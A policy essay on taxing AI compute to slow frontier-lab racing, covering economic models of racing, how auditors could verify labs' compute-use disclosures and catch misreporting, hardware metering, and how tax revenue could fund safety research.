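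A lab that slowed down alone would achieve little. If it moved to the common pace, its rivals would cut their research only from 50 to 35 per cent of their compute. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as under a common rule. With a tax on all three labs, none would have to go first.

Gan does not model a tax, but the same equations give a rough idea of the size needed. Suppose a tax cost a lab 1.1 per cent of its expected value for each month sooner it finished. Because a lab counts only a third of the danger, the tax would lower its bar by three times that much, from 0.083 to about 0.05. The labs would then put 11 per cent of their compute into research, take 28 months, and face a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe. For a lab worth $1.5 trillion, the tax would be about $16 billion a month.

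This implies a very high tax rate. At a research share of 11 per cent, a lab could finish a month sooner by moving less than 2 per cent of its compute into research. If its compute cost $103 billion a year, as Anthropic's five largest contracts will on average, that shift would use less than $4 billion of compute over the whole period. Raising $16 billion of tax from it would require a rate of roughly 400 per cent on research compute. The calculation mixes one company's 2026 finances with a hypothetical future race, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

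Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that labs might slow down without a tax. Two firms each choose a speed between zero and a maximum. Safety advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of it. A firm's profit grows at rate α as it advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival does. In the simplest case, the hazard is the same at any distance ahead of safety. If safety advances at a fraction g of the maximum speed,

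- the firms cannot sustain a safe pace if the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β);
- they may either race or keep to a safe pace if it is between that and (1 − g)α;
- an all-out race is no longer stable if it is above (1 − g)α.

With α at 2, β at 1 and safety advancing at half the maximum speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between them both firms would be better off at the safe pace, but they may race anyway because each expects the other to. If safety advances at nine-tenths of the maximum speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to restrain the firms. Development costs nothing in this model. A tax on development would reduce the gain from getting ahead, so it would probably lower both cutoffs, much as a lower α would, but Fudenberg and Koh do not test this.

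Fudenberg and Koh also test what happens when a firm can hide its best models for some time before releasing them. The firm can build a lead before its rival notices. If the delay is long enough, the firms can no longer sustain a safe pace unless the danger is very high. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a benefit in outside evaluators who track what labs have built internally. Auditors who checked compute tax returns could make restraint easier in the same way, if the other labs learned the results.

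### Is compute like carbon?

A carbon tax can charge every polluter the same price because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it. felipecalerof points out that a computing operation spent on frontier research is not equivalent in this way to one spent in a start-up. The reader of the 2023 data-tax proposal said that the first company to reach a new level of capability creates most of the risk.

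Suppose ten companies each train a model with the same amount of compute. The first does $10 billion of expected harm, and each of the nine imitators does $100 million. A uniform tax that raised $10.9 billion, the total expected harm, would charge each company $1.09 billion. The first would pay about a ninth of the harm it did, and each imitator would pay about 11 times the harm it did. The tax would be too low to stop the most harmful run, and it would discourage nine runs that did much less harm.

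The objection is strongest against taxing companies far behind the frontier. It is weaker against taxing close rivals, which can do a lot of harm without ever being first because they affect how fast the leader goes. In the racing paper, Gan adds a fourth lab while holding total danger at any given pace constant, so the newcomer brings no danger of its own. The chance of catastrophe still rises from 75 to 81 per cent, because each lab has one more rival to beat and puts as much compute as it can into research.

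Economists also disagree about whether developers behind the leader are dangerous in themselves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leader's position matters. Jensen and colleagues try two versions, one in which every developer can cause a disaster and one in which only the winner can. Their condition on θ holds in both, so the disagreement does not affect whether a general price rise improves safety, though it does affect who should pay the most.

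The reader's suggested fix was to tax only models above some fraction of the size of the current best, measured in training operations, in proportion to how far they exceed it. If the threshold were 30 per cent and the largest run so far had used 10²⁶ operations, a developer would pay tax on 7 × 10²⁵ operations for a new run of that size, and on 10²⁵ for a run of 4 × 10²⁵. The tax on the larger run would be seven times as high, compared with two and a half times under a flat rate. Once somebody had trained a model with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would rise to 1.2 × 10²⁶, and another run of 10²⁶ would not be taxed.

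This would let a lab pay less for the same AI system if it waited for a rival to advance the frontier, which would weaken the incentive behind most of the racing in Gan's model.

But the threshold rises whenever somebody breaks the record, so the tax would get lighter for everyone else as the frontier became more dangerous. A regulator would also need to know the size of the best unreleased model, and training size is an increasingly poor measure of capability. felipecalerof notes that limits on only the leaders let more followers catch up, as this tax would. In Jensen's account, safety is lower when competitors are evenly matched, and can be especially low when one has only a small lead.

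Progressive rates on total research compute would probably work better. They would charge the few companies that could be first far more than everyone else, though they wouldn't identify the first mover. felipecalerof proposes a tax of this kind, with a hard cap above it.

### When a tax should start

felipecalerof argues that time is worth most in a "critical window" of capabilities, just before AI becomes dangerous. By then researchers can run experiments on systems similar to the ones they are worried about, and AI can help with the safety work. A month spent studying today's models may be worth much less. A short slowdown that ends before the window begins would delay the window without making it longer, and the overhang could even make it shorter.

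A constant tax has the same problem even if it is permanent, because it delays every milestone by the same amount. Suppose a lab's compute triples every year and grows ninefold while the lab is in the window, and the elasticity of demand is 1.

| Tax | Time in the window |
|---|---|
| None | 2 years |
| Price doubled long before the window and held there | 2 years |
| Price doubled as the lab enters the window | About 2 years and 8 months |
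| Tax that rises each year and cuts growth to twofold | About 3 years and 2 months |

The early tax would still give governments and safety researchers about eight more months before the window opened. If safety research mostly needs time, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, a delay at any point helps, but an early delay does little if the research mostly needs access to more capable models.

Gan tested the timing by inserting a 12-month pause at different points in the 18-month period, with the freed compute going to safety research. The table shows how many percentage points each pause took off the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

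| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall if the pause starts at once | Fall at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Three times higher | All | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Three times higher | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

Early knowledge protects against every later model, so waiting helps only if safety research becomes more productive and much of that knowledge goes out of date. Even then, waiting gains only three points. At the lab's usual level of safety research, a short pause after about month 16 would do more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and little of the danger is still ahead.

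This does not refute felipecalerof, because Gan's analysis starts when AI can already automate all software engineering, which may be inside the critical window. Gan's results therefore provide little evidence about a tax that started years earlier. They do suggest that, once the window opens, acting early is better than waiting for the perfect moment.

Nobody knows exactly where the window is, so felipecalerof would tie changes in the tax rate to triggers such as tests for dangerous capabilities, measurements of how much AI speeds up a lab's own research, and the share of compute that labs use internally. Starting early at a low rate would put the reporting rules and inspectors in place, so the government could raise the rate later. But a government with this power may use it when it isn't needed. Staying in the window longer also gives thieves more chances to steal powerful models, and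 researchers may eventually learn all they can from models at that level.

### Taxing safety work too

Safety researchers use the same chips as everyone else, so a tax on all compute makes their experiments more expensive. In the example based on Jensen and colleagues' equations, doubling the price made developers cut their safety compute by about half. When θ is 2, a tax on all compute would lower the chance of disaster from 9.8 to 8.7 per cent, and exempting safety compute would lower it further, to 7.6 per cent. When θ is 0.5, the chance of disaster would rise to 10.9 per cent under a tax on all compute but fall to 8.8 per cent with the exemption.

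A compute tax that also fell on safety work could lose most of the benefit of the delay, depending on how much safety research relies on compute. In all three of Gan's papers, half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, and the rest depends on the share of a lab's compute that goes to safety, not the amount. A tax that halved all of a lab's compute would therefore lengthen the 18-month period by about four months without slowing safety research, and by the end the extra knowledge would make any given model about 30 per cent less dangerous. If learning depended on the amount of safety compute instead, safety research would slow by 15 per cent, and the same delay would make the model only 7 per cent less dangerous.

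Exempting safety research from the tax would cost the government little. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that safety took about 6 per cent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026. The harder problem is deciding what counts as safety research, since it can also make models more capable.

An exemption would stop the tax from shrinking safety research, but it also would not make that research grow. A lab that cut its capabilities research could use the freed chips to serve customers, who bring in far more money. In Gan's allocation paper, raising safety's share of a lab's compute from 5 to about 15 per cent at customers' expense, with more of it early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent in a less dangerous scenario. The best rule Gan tested that also took compute from capabilities research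 lowered the chance by less than one further percentage point.

Compute for safety should come from customers if they would get more than 63.5 per cent of all compute once the race was over, and from capabilities research if they would get less. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 per cent of its compute spending went on something other than paying customers. On those figures, taking compute from capabilities research would cause less delay, because research uses so much of it. That favours a tax on capabilities research, but only if something else directs the freed compute to safety.

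More safety work can also encourage labs to go faster. In the racing paper, Gan makes every lab raise the share of its compute spent on safety from 5 to 25 per cent. The labs respond by raising capabilities research from 50 to 75 per cent, leaving nothing for customers, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 per cent. If they spent the same 25 per cent on safety but kept to a common pace, it would fall to 4 per cent.

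felipecalerof suggests rewarding results instead of labels. A lab could earn a higher limit on its research compute by producing an approved safety case, meaning a documented argument that it can manage the faster progress safely. The equivalent under a tax would be a larger untaxed allowance. Labs would then have a reason to do safety research that works, and an exemption for anything called safety research would matter less. But somebody would have to judge the safety cases, and a lab with a weak one would have billions of dollars riding on the verdict.

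## How could auditors check what is owed?

A lab would have an incentive to slant its tax return, as it does its safety case, because reporting research compute as compute used to serve customers would cut its tax bill. The tax authority would therefore need evidence beyond the lab's own summary. How much access to the lab auditors need to get that evidence depends on the tax base.

### From counting chips to reading logs

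A chip levy is the easiest tax to check. An auditor can compare makers' sales records, importers' customs declarations and buyers' invoices without entering a lab. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies have very much compute, which also helps.

An hourly tax needs a record of how long each chip ran. For rented chips, both the cloud company and its customer have that record, so if the cloud company declared fewer hours than it billed, its customers' accounts would prove it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor compute and enforce rules about it, on a scale from deployable now to speculative. It puts cloud companies' billing records in the group most ready to deploy, because they already cover chip-hours, chip types, power draw and network traffic. But each company's records cover only its own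 customers. When a lab owns and runs its own chips, nobody outside the lab keeps such records, and the main independent check is the electricity meter.

Auditors would have weaker evidence for checking a tax on training FLOP. Ansari finds that the compute rules tried so far in the EU, the United States and the UK rely on figures companies report themselves, which none of the three has an independent technical way to confirm.

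Under a token tax, a company could misreport its token count or, Irwin and colleagues warn, secretly answer with a cheaper model than the customer chose. To check the count from outside, they want researchers to develop watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a model's output, and trusted execution environments, which are secure areas of a processor that can certify what ran in them. Until these methods are ready, auditors would need access to the model itself, which is harder to write into law because labs treat the details as intellectual property. If the outside check failed, the company would pay a standard charge, an idea taken from oil taxation in countries such as Norway. The plan also relies on cloud companies to confirm token counts, but Google runs its own models in its own data centres, so it would be confirming its own count.

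A tax on research compute depends on what the compute was used for. Billing records, meters and token counts don't show this, so someone has to read the lab's own logs.

### Logging and sorting the work

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a plan published in November with the AI Futures Project, contains the most detailed procedure for auditing compute use. Its reports, called Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, are designed to support a 15 per cent cap on capabilities research, but a tax return would need the same information.

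The lab starts by keeping a database of every job run on its chips, with the hours, the type of chip and the person or account behind each job. Entries for customer use also list the model, the number of tokens and whether the lab later trains on the result. Entries for research list the code and datasets. If an AI agent started the job, the entry identifies that agent, so an auditor can trace a chain of jobs back to the person who started it. For customers whose agreements say the lab keeps none of their text, the entries have token counts but no transcripts.

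Next, the lab converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. If a lab used 400 million hours on H100s and 200 million on a newer chip that the regulator counts as three H100s, its total is 1 billion H100-equivalent hours. If the regulator counted the newer chip as two and a half H100s, the total would be 900 million and the tax would fall by a tenth, so choosing the ratio is part of setting the tax rate. No single ratio will be right for every use, because a new chip may speed up customer service more than it speeds up training.

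The conversion is impossible without a record of the chip type, which some computing centres don't keep. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered*, a web page about one of its research clusters, values 810,100 GPU-hours at about $2.7 million. It gives this figure only as an estimate because the cluster's accounting software records that a job used a GPU but not which model.

The lab then sorts the jobs by purpose, partly with AI tools and partly by hand. Dean and Larsen count any job that improves capabilities as capabilities compute, even if it also helps safety. That covers experiments on algorithms and data, data generation, training more capable models, and the lab's own use of AI to support any of these. The lab also estimates its idle compute, meaning spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in service.

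It publishes the results, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its conversion ratios, an estimate of its error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. Dean and Larsen want all this to go through a channel with penalties for false reporting, such as financial filings, and a tax return would already be such a channel.

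The random sample can catch even a small amount of mislabelling. If a tenth of the compute that a lab reported as non-capabilities was really used for capabilities, a sample of 30 projects would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only 2 per cent was, the chance would be 45 per cent for one sample and 91 per cent for four samples over eight weeks. These figures assume that the auditor can recognise a mislabelled project from the lab's own description of it.

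In the last step, an independent auditor confirms the disclosure. Dean and Larsen argue that this basic version is not robust enough to verify a real slowdown, which would give labs strong reasons to cheat. They think extra measures could let auditors limit the error to about 6 per cent even with those incentives. They published the plan quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

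### The example as a tax return

In Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, a lab spends 64 per cent of its compute on capabilities research and 19 per cent on serving customers. Another 2 per cent serves customers but also produces training material, and their summary counts it as capabilities. The shares in the disclosure add up to 100 per cent if this 2 per cent is separate from the 19. Suppose that the lab used 1 billion H100-equivalent hours in a quarter, as much as about 457,000 chips running nonstop, and that the tax on capabilities compute is $2 an hour, which is 100 per cent of a $2 price.

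| Line of the return | Share of compute | Hours (millions) | Tax ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 640 | 1,280 |
| Customer use that feeds training | 2% | 20 | 40 |
| Other customer use | 19% | 190 | 0 |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 40 | 0 |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 40 | 0 |
| Idle | 7% | 70 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 1,000 | 1,320 |

The lab would save $100 million a quarter by moving five percentage points of its compute from the top line to an untaxed one. If the 6 per cent error applied to all of the lab's compute, it would amount to 60 million hours and $120 million in tax, or 9 per cent of the bill.

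The effect of errors of that size on the slowdown depends on how they arise. If a lab can hide at most 60 million hours, it will hide them all and still owe $2 on the next hour of research, so the government loses money but the lab has as much reason to cut back as before. If it can hide one hour in every ten, each extra hour of research adds only $1.80 in tax on average, and the tax slows it less.

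The standard charge in Irwin and colleagues' token tax could work here too. When an auditor couldn't confirm a return, the lab would owe tax as if 80 per cent of its compute had gone on capabilities, which is $1.6 billion in this example. Good logs would then save the lab $280 million a quarter, and the lab would have to produce the evidence itself. The standard share would need to be higher than almost any lab's true share, because a lab whose true share was higher than the standard could save money by keeping bad records.

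### Hours on the wrong line

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland 2026), also written for the AI Futures Project, divides the auditor's work into two tasks, confirming that the compute in the logs went where the lab claims and making sure that the lab has no compute outside the logs.

Some mistakes in the logs will come from honest disagreements about categories. Dean and Larsen's broad definition makes most mixed cases taxable, though they expect many edge cases. The best cross-check is to trace where a project's results are used. Each training run's entry lists its code and datasets, so if the next model uses data from a project that the lab had left untaxed, the auditor can reclassify the project and bill the lab for the tax. This check would miss a researcher who learns something useful in an exempt experiment and rewrites the code from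 memory, which only interviews are likely to reveal.

If a lab reported research as customer use, its revenue per dollar of customer compute should fall. In the example, the 190 million customer hours cost $380 million at $2 an hour. If the lab earned $7 for each dollar of that compute, about what Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026, its revenue would be $2.66 billion. Moving 100 million research hours to the customer line would save $200 million in tax, but the lab would appear to earn only about $4.60 for each dollar of compute. A price cut or a surge of free users could also explain the fall, so the auditor would check the token counts too. If the customer hours had risen and the tokens hadn't, the lab would have to explain why.

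Real customers can do a lab's research for it. For example, a data company could use the lab's model to write training examples and then sell them to the lab. The AI Futures Project's plan would address this by having labs agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data. A tax could allow both and charge for the hours, as the second line of the return does. In either case, auditors would cross-check by tracing every training dataset to its source.

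Idle time is the easiest item to inflate, because there is no work for auditors to check. Declaring 10 per cent idle time instead of 7 would save $60 million. Busy chips draw more power than idle ones, so the electricity bill would reveal a large false claim. But power use also varies from job to job, and that variation could easily hide a three-percentage-point difference.

### Hours missing from the return

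A lab can also do research on chips it doesn't own. Dean and Larsen count this outside compute among the loopholes that worry them most, because a lab can use it without anyone lying outright, and they want labs to declare explicitly that they aren't using it. Lifland adds that a lab could do its research with models that other companies sell, in which case the compute would be recorded as a competitor's customer use.

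Ordinary auditors already have to work out which of several related companies should report an asset. Usvyatsky (2026), in *What Makes a Critical Audit Matter Useful to Investors?*, discusses Meta's AI data centre in Louisiana, which involves a separate legal entity. Meta's auditor, EY, flagged the question of whether that entity's assets and debts belong on Meta's balance sheet. The answer depends on who has the power to direct the activities that matter most to the venture's finances. Investors can't check this because the contracts aren't public, but EY could read them. A compute auditor would need to read contracts like these and could check them against the lab's payments, since a lab that uses another company's chips normally pays for them somehow.

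Ansari describes rules that would make each cloud company identify its large customers and their real owners, but a customer could still split its work among several companies so that each sees only a small part. The tax authority would have to add up each owner's hours across all of them. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, studied developers who split or modify workloads to avoid regulation, and concluded that detection from cloud companies' data can probably work. Splitting matters most if the tax has an allowance or a threshold. Under a flat tax on every hour, a lab gains nothing from splitting as long as somebody reports all the parts.

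Auditors could look for unregistered chips by comparing makers' sales records with the lab's list of equipment. If makers had sold a lab 500,000 chips and its data centres listed 460,000, the missing 40,000 could have run for 88 million hours in a quarter. The unpaid tax would be $175 million if all of that time went to capabilities research. Some of the missing chips would turn out to be broken or resold. To find the rest, auditors could use electricity records and infrared images, which can reveal an undeclared data centre, according to Ansari. But power use alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and no published study gives a false-alarm rate for such methods. Smuggled chips and data centres abroad are harder to find, because the records may be out of the tax authority's reach.

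### The auditors already inside

Outside examiners have recently begun working inside the labs, though their job is to assess risk. For its 2026 Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed non-public evidence about whether AI agents could cause harm inside the companies. Each company received a private report and could approve which of its confidential evidence appeared in the public one, but had no editorial control.

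In September, Amodei proposed that labs give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Anthropic gave six METR staff that access in October, including company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal systems as its own risk assessment teams (NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* carries the Reuters account). Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can object to those in public. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues.

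Most evaluators have less access. NDTV describes three tiers of access at Anthropic. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is in the top tier. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and the chipmaker Nvidia, have signed a White House agreement to work with independent evaluators.

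The access that METR, an independent evaluator, has to Anthropic's information would cover much of what a tax auditor needs. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish some information, such as compute information, because it is commercially sensitive, so it gives evaluators deep access instead. But METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. A tax auditor could probably do without the architecture. Lacking customer data would be a bigger problem, because a lab would want to report its research compute as customer use. A tax auditor would also need legal powers, since the current arrangements are voluntary and a lab could end them if its tax bill got too high.

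The AI Futures Project, which proposed auditors with a privileged employee's access, also suggests that interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be enough to check a lab's compute split without auditors, if the government is willing to impose harsh penalties. This is plausible for large amounts of compute, because relabelling 100 million hours of research would take the cooperation of many engineers who know what their jobs were for. It works less well for borderline cases, where the engineers may sincerely believe the label is right.

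### Who picks the auditor, and who pays

At present the labs choose their own evaluators. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares a market in AI audits to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency refused to give a package the top rating, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government approval, but any penalty for lax ratings was years away, and in the meantime a strict agency lost business. Accountants have sometimes faced light penalties too, such as the $745,000 fine paid by the accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022.

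Government licensing doesn't solve this by itself. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft bill from June 2026 that would have the US government license audit organisations and require frontier developers to hire one, but the developers would still be the customers. Licensing can also be done carelessly. The Pentagon uses private assessors to check its contractors' cybersecurity, and Shaw's (2026) *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses In Cybersecurity Certification Vetting, Heightening Compliance Risks* reports that two of 11 inspected assessors had been authorised without signing the required background agreements and codes of conduct.

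The government could assign the auditors, move them between labs every few years and pay them from the tax revenue, so the labs would fund their own inspection without hiring the inspectors.

Auditing a lab would cost little compared with the tax. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. A hundred auditors at $400,000 a year each would cost $40 million, less than 1 per cent of the $5.3 billion a year that the lab in the example would owe. Finding a hundred people who understand a frontier lab's research, and who would rather audit it than work there, could be harder than paying them.

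All of those people would know things that the lab's rivals want to learn. For example, how a lab divides its compute among projects shows which research it considers most promising. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists suitable protections, including periodic reviews of who can see what, outside security experts, and security tests at least once a year. An auditor who held every lab's records would be a more valuable target for spies than any single lab. The AI Futures Project suggests giving part of the work to AI systems, because people can erase an AI auditor's memory after it reads the records. Labs might reasonably worry about who controls the AI system.

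### Meters on the chips

Hardware could give the auditor a count that doesn't depend on the lab's software. Nvidia's H100 has counters for operations and data traffic, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against a company determined to cheat, because its engineers can access them through the chip's built-in software and Nvidia designed them for finding faults. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn that today's GPUs produce little data that an outsider can trust, and that a well-resourced owner can modify the chips. They explore whether an outsider could judge how a GPU is being used by measuring its computation.

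Two sturdier designs would need new hardware. One spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each of which counts down an allowance and stops the chip when it runs out. Ansari estimates that these blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of the chip area on an H100. The other design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case to monitor everything that goes into and out of the AI chip. This is easier to protect, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that wide adoption would take another four. Even if chipmakers had started in 2026, such meters would not be common before late 2031.

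Equipment added to existing data centres could arrive sooner. The AI Futures Project mentions network taps, which copy or measure the traffic between machines, and software proofs that a lab couldn't easily fake without tampering with its own hardware. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* sketches a system that inspectors could retrofit for an arms-control-style agreement between rival states. Cankaya calls it a working draft and asks experts to find the mistakes. The AI Futures Project expects auditors inside the labs and ordinary law enforcement to be enough for a tax within one country.

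A perfect meter on every chip would record the total number of hours, which is all that a tax on chip-hours needs, and would expose false idle time and missing machines. But it wouldn't answer the hardest question, which is what the hours were used for, so a tax on research compute would still depend on the logs. Software that classifies workloads wouldn't reliably show this either. Ansari reports a classifier that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative tests, but nobody has systematically tested such classifiers on companies trying to fool them. Telling training apart from other computing also doesn't identify research that consists of running a finished model.

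### Catching errors in time

If labs cared only about money, auditors could miss most false returns and still deter cheating. Suppose the fine is twice the unpaid tax. A lab that evades $100 million in tax would come out $100 million ahead if undetected and $200 million behind if caught, so cheating pays only if the chance of getting caught is below one in three.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two rival countries that agree to pause AI development. In its example, which uses made-up values, each country values the pause at 2.5, a secret advance that succeeds at 3.2, and an open race at 1. A country caught cheating ends up in the race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1), or about 32 per cent.

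But the violation has to be discovered before the cheating country catches up with the other. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that breaks the agreement later has more chips and closes the same gap faster. The lagging country starts six months behind and needs the following times to catch up.

| Months into the pause | Time to catch up | Detection rate needed (findings per month) |
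|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.032 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.044 |
| 18.9 | 6.9 months | 0.056 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 |

At a detection rate of 0.032 per month, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a violation. The two countries share the inspections, and neither will pay for a rate above 0.056, because the monitoring would cost more than the pause is worth to it. The agreement therefore stops working after 18.9 months. It would last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, and the countries would never sign if monitoring cost twice as much.

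An auditor who finds a false return after two years can collect the tax with interest, but the lab has already done the research, and the delay the tax should have caused is lost. As labs' compute grows, each month of undetected cheating also allows more research. This is a good reason to prefer Dean and Larsen's fortnightly reports, with auditors permanently on site, to an annual return.

Monitoring that deters cheating can still fail to stop it. At the 32 per cent threshold in Gan's example, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time. Holding that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, far more than either country would pay for. Deterring a close rival also takes more monitoring. If the lagging country has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much.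 The leading labs are probably closer to that case than to Gan's main one.

Monitoring is limited in Gan's model because either country can refuse to sign the agreement. A lab can't refuse a tax audit, so the government could pay for as much monitoring as the tax revenue would cover.

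## What would the tax raise, and how could it pay for safety research?

A compute tax could raise far more than its auditors would cost. If sellers pass the whole tax on to buyers, the yearly revenue is

revenue = rate × untaxed spending × (1 + rate)^(−elasticity)

Untaxed spending is what buyers would have spent without the tax, and the last factor is the fraction of those purchases that they still make. The table shows what the tax would raise if untaxed spending on AI chips were $500 billion a year, a round number for illustration. The fall in purchases is in brackets.

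| Rate | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $117 billion (6%) | $100 billion (20%) | $80 billion (36%) |
| 100% | $406 billion (19%) | $250 billion (50%) | $125 billion (75%) |
| 300% | $990 billion (34%) | $375 billion (75%) | $94 billion (94%) |

At any given rate, the more the levy slows purchases, the less money it raises. But a government can choose the rate, while it can't choose the price elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is 1 or less, a higher rate slows purchases more and also raises more money, so the two aims don't conflict. If it is above 1, revenue peaks at a rate of 1 ÷ (elasticity − 1), which is 100 per cent for an elasticity of 2. Any higher rate slows AI further but raises less money.

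The conflict that Gordon and Patel describe can therefore be mild. In the table, a 100 per cent levy at an elasticity of 1 halves purchases and still raises $250 billion. Their point is stronger if the tax has to fix the federal budget. Michel similarly complains that even a 100 per cent tax on the $1.4 trillion of AI spending in one optimistic forecast for 2027 wouldn't cover the federal deficit, but safety research needs much less money.

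Revenue is also a poor measure of whether the tax is working. If chips are so scarce that sellers absorb the whole 100 per cent levy, buyers still pay $500 billion, the government takes $250 billion of it, and purchases don't fall. The government would collect the same amount if sellers passed the whole levy on to buyers and, at an elasticity of 1, purchases halved.

### Using real chip sales

Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the three months to 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). At that rate, annual sales would be about $430 billion. A 100 per cent levy on those sales would raise about $350 billion a year at a price elasticity of demand of 0.3, $215 billion at 1 and $108 billion at 2.

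The $430 billion includes networking equipment and ordinary processors, which a levy on AI chips might not cover, and leaves out chips from other companies, such as Google's TPUs. It also includes worldwide sales, so a levy in one country would raise less. Nvidia's data-centre sales rose 110 per cent in a year, and Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that the company expects its total revenue to rise by about 12 per cent in the following quarter.

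Nvidia could afford to absorb a large levy. Its gross margin was 74.8 per cent, so a product that sold for $1 cost about 25 cents to make. If a 100 per cent levy didn't raise the buyer's price, Nvidia would keep 50 cents of that dollar and still make a gross profit of about 25 cents.

A tax on capabilities research compute would have a much smaller base. In the example tax return based on Dean and Larsen's disclosure, one lab owed about $5.3 billion a year. Gordon and Patel point out that the base of a tax on training shrinks as training becomes more efficient. So far labs have used efficiency gains to do more training rather than buy less compute, but a high tax might change that.

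### What safety research gets now

Most of the money for AI safety research outside the labs comes from philanthropy. The funders listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for the field's donors and grant-seekers, gave a little over $500 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. More than half of the 2026 total is from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. These figures are mostly best guesses and include some double counting. They also overstate the growth, because the 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving includes only the grants it made public.

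The labs also do their own safety research. At Anthropic, safety research used about 6 per cent of research compute in the one week for which Gan reports a figure. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026. If safety research took the same share of that spending, it cost about $350 million, excluding salaries.

Governments spend less. DSIT (2025), the UK's technology ministry, planned to give its AI Security Institute £60 million a year until 2029/30, slightly less than the £66 million it had in 2025/26. The October 2026 Budget then added £120 million, equal to two years of that planned funding, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The US equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received $10 million in fiscal year 2026. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit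 from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a bill to make the centre permanent in law would give it $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks it will need closer to $100 million.

The table's lowest revenue figure for the 100 per cent levy, $125 billion, is about 70 times what the philanthropists expected to give in 2026. The lab in the tax-return example would alone owe about three times what they expected to give.

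Much more private money may be coming even without a tax. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, once Anthropic and OpenAI go public, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Anthropic has since listed. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, gave away about $7.6 million in 2024 and promised at least $1 billion for 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The funder bulletin's guess is that a quarter of the $1 billion will go to AI safety.

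### How much more the field could use

The supply of researchers is the first limit on spending. At $400,000 a year each, $125 billion would employ more than 300,000 people. There were about 400 safety researchers worldwide in 2022, according to the 2023 profits-tax post. The field has grown since then, but new organisations still hire tens of people at a time. The new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, founded by the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, wants 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and 30 to 100 by September 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. At $400,000 each, a hundred mathematicians would cost $40 million a year.

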